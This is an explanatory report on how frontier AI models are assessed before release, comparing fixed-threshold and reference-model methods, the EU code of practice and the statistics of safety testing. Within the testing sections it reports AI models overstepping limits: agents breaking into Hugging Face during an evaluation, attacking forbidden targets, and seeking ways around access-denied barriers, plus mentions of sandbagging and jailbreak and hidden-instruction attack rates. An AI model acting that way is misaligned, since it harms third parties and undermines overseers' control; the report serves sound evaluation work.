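# Comparative and single-system assessment of frontier AI models before release

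## The two kinds of assessment and the question between them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Pre-release evaluation tests such a model, and the protections around it, before the developer makes it available outside the company. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, add protections first, restrict it to certain users or keep it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from sandboxed research, through employee use, to availability for outside customers. OpenAI writes there that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

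An evaluation body, meaning any organisation that tests models and reports on them, can support that decision in two ways. In a single-system assessment, it judges one model against a standard that does not depend on how other models perform. In a comparative assessment, it judges a model, or a way of releasing it, relative to one or more others. Both kinds of assessment can use the same tests.

The two kinds of assessment also mix in practice. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing that the institute was working towards. In this scheme, comparison with older models helps decide how closely the institute examines a new one. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with reporting. If they suggest that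 the model is more capable than the previous best models in a worrying area, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work. A large jump or an alarming finding leads to expert attacks on the model and sometimes to studies with human participants, which can take several weeks.

### Three separate questions

Public argument about a release tends to mix up three questions: whether the model is safe enough, whether it is safer than another model, and which way of releasing it is best. To judge whether a model is safe enough, an evaluation body needs a limit on risk and an estimate of the model's risk, neither of which depends on how competitors perform. To judge whether it is safer than another model, the body needs like-for-like measurements of both but no limit. Choosing a way of releasing it means comparing the risks and benefits of different kinds of access to the same model, such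 as a public service on the developer's own computers or weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) that anyone can download.

A dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5, which arose after its release, raised all three questions. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, the order came after another company discovered a jailbreak, a way around the model's protections. It was not based on any finding that Fable 5 posed more risk than other models. Sexton objects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has similar capabilities, was treated very differently, which is a comparative complaint. His remedy is a mandatory review built on the question "Is this model safe to release?", which concerns one model at a time. He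 also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to have access before the public does, which concerns how to release a model. Answering one of these questions would not have settled the others. If the two models were alike, the government could have treated them equally by restricting both or neither. Sexton's source for the similarity is an article comparing the two models at coding, which is thin evidence that they carry similar risk.

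To illustrate the separation, suppose an evaluation body could estimate each of three models' chance of contributing to a catastrophe during its first year of availability, and had set a limit of 10 in 10,000.

| | Risk as a public service | Risk as downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 12 |
| Model B | 4 | 20 |
| Model C | 8 | 40 |
| Limit | 10 | 10 |

Model A is the safest of the three in both columns, and model C the least safe. All three exceed the limit if their weights are downloadable, and all three stay under it as public services. If an evaluation body published only the order A, B, C, readers could not tell these two situations apart. Publishing only passes and fails would hide the fourfold difference between A and C as public services.

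Both judgements depend on how the model is released. Model A as downloadable weights (12) carries more risk than model C as a public service (8), so a claim that A is safer than C must state how each is released. The public service is the lower-risk option for each model, but under a limit of 5, C would fail even as a public service. The lower-risk option is also not necessarily the best one, since the table leaves out the benefits of each.

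Real evaluation bodies rarely have numbers like these. Most of their tests measure what a model can do, and the AI Security Institute wrote that it could not assess risk from such results without detailed modelling of how a capability would lead to harm. Risk also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as the defences of its likely targets. The table shows total, or absolute, risk rather than marginal risk, which is the difference from a chosen baseline, such as a world with today's released models.

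### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its protections hold. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an evaluation on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's builders did not plant any route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), three OpenAI models began with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. When AISI published these results on 1 December 2026, the public already had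 versions of the models, but not the versions AISI tested.

Those versions differ in their safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk from a model. A typical safeguard is a classifier that detects and blocks requests for help with hacking. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled and cautioned that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment. The results are evidence about capability, but the risk of a release also depends on whether the safeguards work, which requires a different test.

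Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability, for example by allowing it more computing time. Help Net Security reports that AISI said bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the model could all improve the Zero Energy results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says the institute treats those results as a minimum. The Astra runs show that those models can do the task under the test conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures leave open whether it would succeed with more help. Anyone who wants to show that a model stays below a limit has to rule out that possibility. In a comparison, a model may come out ahead because testers worked harder on it. The institute's earlier essay listed as an open question how much tailored effort to spend on each model when time is short.

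The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. AISI calls it scaffolding. For example, a harness might let a model open files, run commands and read the resulting error messages. If testers run two models in different harnesses, a difference in scores may come from the harnesses rather than the models.

Faults in the test environment can also affect one kind of assessment more than the other. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. If this helped all three models equally, their ranking may well still hold. Any claim about what a single model could do from outside a properly closed network is much weaker. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

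A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, that triggers required safeguards or bars release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the developers' published frameworks, such a model poses an intolerable risk unless it has sufficient safeguards.

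Certification is a formal statement by an evaluation body that a model meets a stated standard. In the invented table, a certificate for model C might state that the model stays within 10 in 10,000 as a public service. The certificate would have to name the release option, because the same model with downloadable weights is four times over the limit. In an early essay, AISI judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. That judgement is nearly two years old, if not older, but Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, also treats a finding of safety as an assessment rather than a scientific fact.

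A ranking orders models by some measure. The two Astra models tie on success on Zero Energy, so a ranking would have to separate them by something else, such as the median cost of a successful run ($168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra). The meaning of a high rank depends on the measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, on which Scale AI tested roughly 30 frontier models. The typical model answered about half correctly and the top performers about 67%. A chemist would rank the most accurate model first, but the same score can count against it for someone worried about chemical weapons, and the order would change again if some models refused the dangerous questions.

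### Who assesses models, and the case for each kind

Developers assess their own models, and several outside bodies now do so too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research, although it asked for public comment on draft guidance later that month (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). In Britain, AISI tests the most powerful models before release,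 and the government promised it another £120 million in October (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). In September, the White House wanted a US review to come first, which put AISI's access to American models in doubt (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026), but Washington then gave way, according to newspaper reports cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The EU AI Office gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Act requires developers of very capable models to use external experts for testing, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar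 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Independent evaluators do some of this work, and the AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on giving them employee-like access to a developer's models, systems and staff over an extended period, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* terms embedded evaluation. In the United States, the largest developers can still limit such evaluators' access or do without them, the Associated Press notes.

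The case for single-system assessment starts with the point that the people affected by a release bear all of its risk, not only any risk beyond a competitor's. A model can rank first even when every model in the ranking is too dangerous to release. Sexton adds that clearance has value for the public only if someone has judged the model safe on the evidence.

The first argument for comparative assessment is that testers can measure how two models differ without a full account of how a catastrophe would unfold. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a relative assessment is finding that a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one already judged safe enough to release. Comparison is also the only way to check whether a government or an evaluation body treats similar models alike.

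## Judging one model against a fixed threshold

To judge a model against a fixed threshold, an evaluator chooses a way the model could cause serious harm and sets the level of capability or risk at which extra protection becomes necessary. The evaluator then measures how close the model comes to that level. If the model reaches it, the evaluator tests the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether the release can go ahead.

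*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns this procedure into commitments for developers. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Each signatory fully assesses its own model at least once before placing it on the market and reports the results to the EU AI Office.

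### The steps in the EU code

The developer first identifies the large-scale risks its model could pose and writes scenarios for each one. For cyberattacks, a scenario might describe a small criminal group that uses the model to find an unknown flaw in common software and break into a power company. Testers use the scenario to decide what to measure, in this case whether the model can find and exploit such flaws for people who could not do it themselves.

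Under Commitment 4, the developer sets its thresholds as risk tiers, which it must define by what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier would require. It must confirm all this at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, by which time it may already have many of its test results. Because developers choose and justify their own tiers, two developers could hold similar models to different standards.

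Under Commitment 3, the developer gathers background information, such as records of past incidents, and then tests the model with methods that range from question sets to studies of how much the model helps people with a task. Some testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The developer must tell the AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

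Under Commitment 5, safeguards must withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks and further training meant to undo the model's refusals. How strong they need to be depends on how the developer plans to release the model. The developer also compares the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place.

The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may express the result as a probability distribution, as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, or as a word such as "moderate".

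Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, testers may have missed some of its abilities and attackers may get around the safeguards. Reaching a tier does not by itself block a release, but if the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The code relaxes some duties for models similar to a reference model already judged safe.

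### Safety cases and reasonable practicability

Judging a model against a threshold requires an argument that connects test scores to harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways.

A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can challenge separately. Suppose the main claim is that offering a model as a public service will not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. A developer could use capability tests to argue that the model cannot give an attacker enough help to matter. If the model can give that much help, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop attackers from getting it, and support this with evidence about jailbreaks, monitoring and the security of the model's weights.

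Samwald and colleagues ask for something close to a safety case. The developer's report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the developer reached its decision. Anthropic argues in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the danger of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". The argument doesn't cover threats in which deliberate misuse plays a central role, so it could not justify a release on its own.

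British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting each further protection unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under this principle, a model with a risk of 8 in 10,000 would pass a limit of 10 in 10,000, but the developer would still have to add a cheap classifier if it would cut the risk to 4. The principle works best alongside a firm upper limit, since otherwise a developer could defend a very large risk by citing the cost of reducing it. In the EU code, the duty to add safeguards is meant to make the risk acceptable, which is closer to a threshold.

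### GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity

The evidence behind the following decisions comes mainly from before release, and the developers reported it themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

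On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Because the model might already have reached that threshold, OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

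Some of the test results were weaker evidence than they looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, but OpenAI suspected that some of them had been in the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

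The most direct evidence came from trials on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. When the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained unauthorised privileges in the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

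The designation rested on a fixed standard, because a working attack on a hardened system counts regardless of how other models perform. Applying the standard still took judgement, since OpenAI had to decide what counts as hardened and how many systems are "many". Irregular's results leave room for disagreement on both.

The decision to release Astra relied more on comparison. OpenAI required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It supported its judgement partly by noting that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and a more dangerous model may need much better safeguards than the last one had. Four outside teams also found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, a result that does not depend on comparison with the older model. OpenAI's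 own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then addressed. OpenAI has not published some details in the internal report behind the final decision.

### GPT-6 Astra: High in biology

OpenAI used four biology tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether Astra reached the High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company based the tests' numerical thresholds on how well human experts did. Because Astra refuses some sensitive questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that count each refusal as a success, to avoid underestimating the model's ability.

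| Subject of the test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as successes, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High. The result on the hands-on knowledge test depended on how refusals were counted. The human comparison groups were small, with 19 scientists for the published protocols and 12 for the unpublished ones.

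Astra fell short of the Critical level in biology on all four tests, three of them new. On one, which involved predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that choosing thresholds for the three new tests was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds are still fixed, since they don't depend on any other model's score, but experts could reasonably have set them higher or lower.

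### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are fixed thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could greatly help people with only basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. In summaries of its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and concludes that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic's estimates suggest that Opus 5.5 is ahead of the earlier Opus 5 at developing new weapons, so a comparison with Opus 5 could not have cleared the newer model.

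The company gave the more capable Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Opus 5, even though the newer model had not reached the next threshold. These safeguards included limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm.

Anthropic relies more on comparison for models that are not its most capable. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds because Opus 5.5 had not and Sonnet 5.5 was no more capable. It used similar reasoning for the smaller Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 5.5, it may be wrong about all three. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also points out that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

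The wording of a fixed threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 originally focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic's revised version requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but if the new wording is harder to meet, a model that would have reached CB-2 before could now fall below it.

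Critics doubt that developers can keep showing that their models stay below such thresholds. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, argues that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that the model had reached the next autonomy threshold, because the tests had become too easy for it. With one experimental harness, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task where the threshold was 100-fold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down". A staff survey may well give the right answer, but outsiders can't repeat it as they could a test.

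### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This reason refers to a fixed standard, which a model can fail even if it is safer than its predecessor. An outsider would need to see the standard and the test results to check whether the decision also depended on a comparison with other models. The case shows that a developer's own assessment can stop a release, at least when the developer is willing to accept the consequences.

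### What a clean test record can rule out

One working attack is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. It is much harder to show that a model will not do something. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of trials and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

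*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would reveal at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. A 1% bound is a weak guarantee for a widely used model, because a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

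The trials also have to be independent. If testers run ten tasks 30 times each, and the model always behaves the same way on a given task, they have 300 results but only ten independent observations. The upper bound then rises to about 26%.

Even a very large test supports a claim only about conditions like those tested. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed easier, forbidden targets nearby. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The company warns that these results are limited evidence about other tasks.

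In another OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. But when the obstacle was a warning from the work environment, such as an access-denied message, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had seen only the first result might have expected Astra to respect the second kind of barrier too.

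Attackers make the problem worse because they look for conditions where a safeguard fails and can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 14%. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads while working. The company estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but an evaluation body would still have to decide whether 8.5% is low enough.

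### Can anyone estimate the absolute risk?

The main objection to a fixed limit on risk is that nobody can yet estimate the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe well. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from records of past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. An evaluator instead has to combine uncertain estimates of how likely someone is to attempt an attack, to get useful help from the model, to produce a weapon and to use it successfully.

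Errors in these estimates multiply. If each of the four could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the final figure could be off by a factor of 81. With an estimate of 2 in 10,000, the true value could then be anywhere from about 0.025 to 162 in 10,000. If the limit were 10 in 10,000, the evaluator could not tell whether the model passes.

Published assessments often describe risk in words instead of numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. An outsider cannot tell how large that change was. Samwald and colleagues also accept estimates in words, and they invoke the precautionary principle for risks that existing data cannot fully assess. The AI Security Institute says that detailed risk models often depend on highly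 sensitive information about possible attackers and their methods, which makes public checking even harder.

Capability thresholds partly avoid the need to estimate how likely an attack is. If a model clearly cannot help with a dangerous task, it adds little risk through that route, even if an attack is likely. This argument becomes less useful as models improve, because once a model can help, the case for releasing it depends on how often its safeguards will fail and how much harm would follow.

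These difficulties help explain why AISI, in its early essay, thought the science was too immature for independent evaluators to certify models as safe. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit nearly all the capabilities a determined attacker could. It still saw value in checking developers' claims and helping them fix weak safeguards. It is unclear from AISI's later work whether it still considers certification premature. Its warning against applying the Zero Energy results to public use is consistent with the earlier position but does not restate it.

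Supporters of mandatory review, such as Sexton, answer that certification does not require certainty. The developer already has to judge whether a model is safe when it decides whether to release it. If evaluation bodies decline to give a verdict until the science matures, the developer's judgement may be the only one.

The reply is persuasive as long as a certificate makes its limits clear. It could name the model version, release option and safeguards tested, and lapse when any of these changes or a new harness reveals greater abilities. AISI's objection still applies if readers take the certificate as a promise that no catastrophe will happen.

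## Judging a new model against a reference model

Developers often release models that are smaller or cheaper than ones they have already assessed. They can compare the new model with one of these assessed models, called the reference model, instead of repeating every expensive test. If the reference model was acceptable and the new model is no more capable, they infer that the new model is no more dangerous. They make this comparison before releasing the new model, but evidence about the reference model can also come from its public use.

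The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and describes two ways to use it to argue that a new model is safe. The developer can argue that the new model is broadly less capable than one it judged safe even without safeguards. Or it can argue that the new model is about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe, and that the new model will have similar safeguards. The second argument needs more evidence, because a classifier or refusal training that works on one model may work less well on another.

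Both versions can fail even when the scores are accurate. The new model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the reference model, or be more inclined to act against instructions. It may also be much cheaper to run. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an attacker using a model at a tenth of the price can make ten times as many attempts for the same money.

The reference model may also never have been safe. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace. They observe that organisations usually accept existing systems because nothing has gone badly wrong or because no better alternative exists, and rarely measure their risks. Any mistake in accepting an existing system carries over when a new one is judged against it.

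### When a capability comparison is reliable

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers compare a new model with a reference model using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some benchmarks cover general skills, such as mathematical reasoning, because scores on them tend to track ability in specialised fields. Others measure skills more directly related to the risk, such as LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research.

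Evaluators should prompt both models the same way, check that neither saw the answers in training, and find out whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. For example, a new model that scores 55% against the reference model's 60% could still be more capable if it refused a tenth of the questions. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Equal scores mean little if a benchmark is too easy, because two models that both score 99% may still differ greatly on harder tasks. Older benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer. The Forum recommends that experts examine such abilities separately, even if the new model scores lower on the usual tests.

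The Forum considers relative assessment usually sufficient to show that a model below the frontier has not reached a dangerous threshold. If a model is far from any threshold, a modest improvement over the reference model may not call for deeper testing. Close to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability, so many developers decide in advance how large a gain, or how much elapsed time, will trigger a fuller assessment. Developers can't clear the most capable model in existence by showing that it is weaker than a reference model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

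### The conditions in the EU code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives this method a formal role in EU regulation. Appendix 2 allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison for one risk at a time, so a model might qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

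A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with a finding that its risks are acceptable, and the EU AI Office has received the report.
- The developer making the comparison has sufficient visibility into the model, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

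The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
- On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

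The cut-off for older models is 10 July 2025, the publication date given in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information when it judges its visibility into the reference model and compares the two models' scores and characteristics. The code does not quantify this margin, a "negligible" error or a "minor" gain, so developers can use their own judgement, as they do when they set their risk tiers.

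The condition about known differences also has a weakness, because a developer that investigates its model less thoroughly will know of fewer differences. Requiring developers to identify risks before making the comparison reduces this problem, but the benchmarks only have to be lightweight.

### What a developer gains by qualifying

Several duties fall away for a similarly safe or safer model.

| Duty | When it falls away |
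|---|---|
| Having independent outside experts test the model before release | For any risk on which the model qualifies |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For any risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updating the report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Only if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
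| Publishing a summary of the report, where one is needed to assess or reduce risk | If the model qualifies, without a statement of whether this means on every risk |

A developer whose models all qualify also no longer has to publish a summary of its overall safety framework. It still has to identify the risks, justify each model's status to the AI Office and report serious incidents.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an independent evaluation group, shows how a developer might write these rules into its policy. The hypothetical developer runs lighter tests for the risks where its model qualifies for them and full assessments for all other risks. Samwald and colleagues do not list internal testing among the explicit exemptions, so a developer that followed the template would have to show the AI Office that its lighter tests were still adequate.

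A reference model can lose its status, for instance after an incident shows that its risks are not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or apply all the code's requirements to the new model, including any parts of the assessment it skipped. During those six months, the developer must still act on any unacceptable risks from the new model.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether any developer has used Appendix 2, because the developer sends its justification to the AI Office and may not have to publish even a summary. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories and the AI Office discussed how to apply the code's safety measures on 17 July 2026, but that does not show that any signatory had relied on a reference model. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5.5 with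 Opus 5.5 has a similar form, but the company was applying its own thresholds, so the comparison is not evidence that it used Appendix 2.

### Why the reference is usually the developer's own model

The visibility condition rules out most competitors' models. Samwald and colleagues presume that a developer has enough visibility into every model it built itself, and into another company's model if the developer has all the information needed for the full risk assessment, including the model's weights.

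A developer can buy access to a competitor's public service and run benchmarks on it, but it can't inspect the weights or remove the safeguards to find out what the model could do without them. It also may not know when the competitor changes the model. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can run the model privately, train it further and test how easy it is to remove the safeguards.

Downloadable weights may not be enough, because the full assessment can also depend on training details that the other company never published. If the model went on the market after the cut-off, that company must also have completed the code's assessment and reported to the AI Office. The outside models most likely to qualify are therefore well-documented open-weight models that were already on the market by July 2025, or later ones whose developers follow the code.

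This condition distinguishes Appendix 2 from the practice of weighing a model's risk against that of competitors' models, which GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* discusses. That practice could lead a developer to lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. The condition also favours established companies. The chairs drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a newcomer among them may have no earlier model of its own to use as a reference.

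### How much worse is still similar?

Two test scores are rarely identical, so an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a difference is small enough. Medical statisticians use the non-inferiority test for this. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, measures the difference and calculates an upper confidence limit for it. The new model passes only if that limit is below the margin.

Suppose testers attack both models' safeguards in *n* independent trials each. The new model's safeguards fail in a fraction *a* of trials and the reference model's in a fraction *b*. The 95% upper limit for the added failure rate is approximately:

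(*a* − *b*) + 1.645 × √[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n*]

The results below are invented and use a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Trials per model | Reference failure rate | New failure rate | Upper limit on the increase | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 10% | 4.9 points | No |
| 2,000 | 10% | 10% | 1.6 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 10% | 11% | 1.5 points | Yes |

With 200 trials, the two models look identical, but the new one could plausibly be almost 5 points worse. A common mistake is to conclude that the models don't differ because the test found no statistically significant difference. With 20,000 trials, the new model is clearly worse but still passes, because the evaluator chose to tolerate an increase of up to 2 points.

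The sample also has to be large enough that a new model no worse than the reference is likely to pass. If both models truly fail 10% of the time, testers need about 2,800 trials per model for the new one to have an 80% chance of passing. Running both models on the same tasks can reduce this number.

The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" in the EU code is less precise than a non-inferiority test. A developer could run a small test, find that the new model scores 3 points higher and attribute the gap to measurement error. A small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, so the developer has a reason to collect more data. The code separately requires a safety margin for measurement errors, which serves a similar purpose, but the AI Office would have to decide how wide that margin should be.

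Comparisons across several benchmarks need some tolerance. If a new model and its reference were equally capable and took ten independent tests with no tied scores, the new model would score lower on all ten only about once in a thousand times. A strict reading of the rule that every score must be lower or equal would therefore fail almost every model that is equal to its reference.

Connecting the margin to actual harm is harder. A 2-point rise in the jailbreak success rate does not mean a 2-point rise in the chance of a catastrophe, and the same gain on a biology benchmark may matter far more near a dangerous threshold than well below it. The statistical test can control measurement error, but experts still have to justify the margin.

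### Drift through a chain of references

A small tolerance can add up if each model becomes the reference for the next. Take an original model whose safeguards fail in 10% of attacks, and a margin of 2 points. Leaving statistical error aside, these are the highest failure rates that could pass:

| Model | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% |
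| First successor | 12% | 12% |
| Second successor | 14% | 12% |
| Third successor | 16% | 12% |
| Fourth successor | 18% | 12% |
| Fifth successor | 20% | 12% |

After five steps, the failure rate has doubled, although no single comparison showed an increase of more than 2 points. A chain of *k* comparisons, each with a margin *M*, can raise the failure rate by *kM*, while comparing every version with the same reference limits the total increase to *M*. Decreases at some steps need not offset increases at others, because a developer has a commercial reason to choose the most capable version that still qualifies.

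The EU code probably blocks chains of comparisons. Suppose model B skipped outside evaluation because it was similar to model A, and the developer now wants to compare model C with B. If B went on the market after the cut-off date, it can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment. The rule for when a reference model loses that status refers to completing the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that a model like B has not completed it. The developer would then have to compare C with A.

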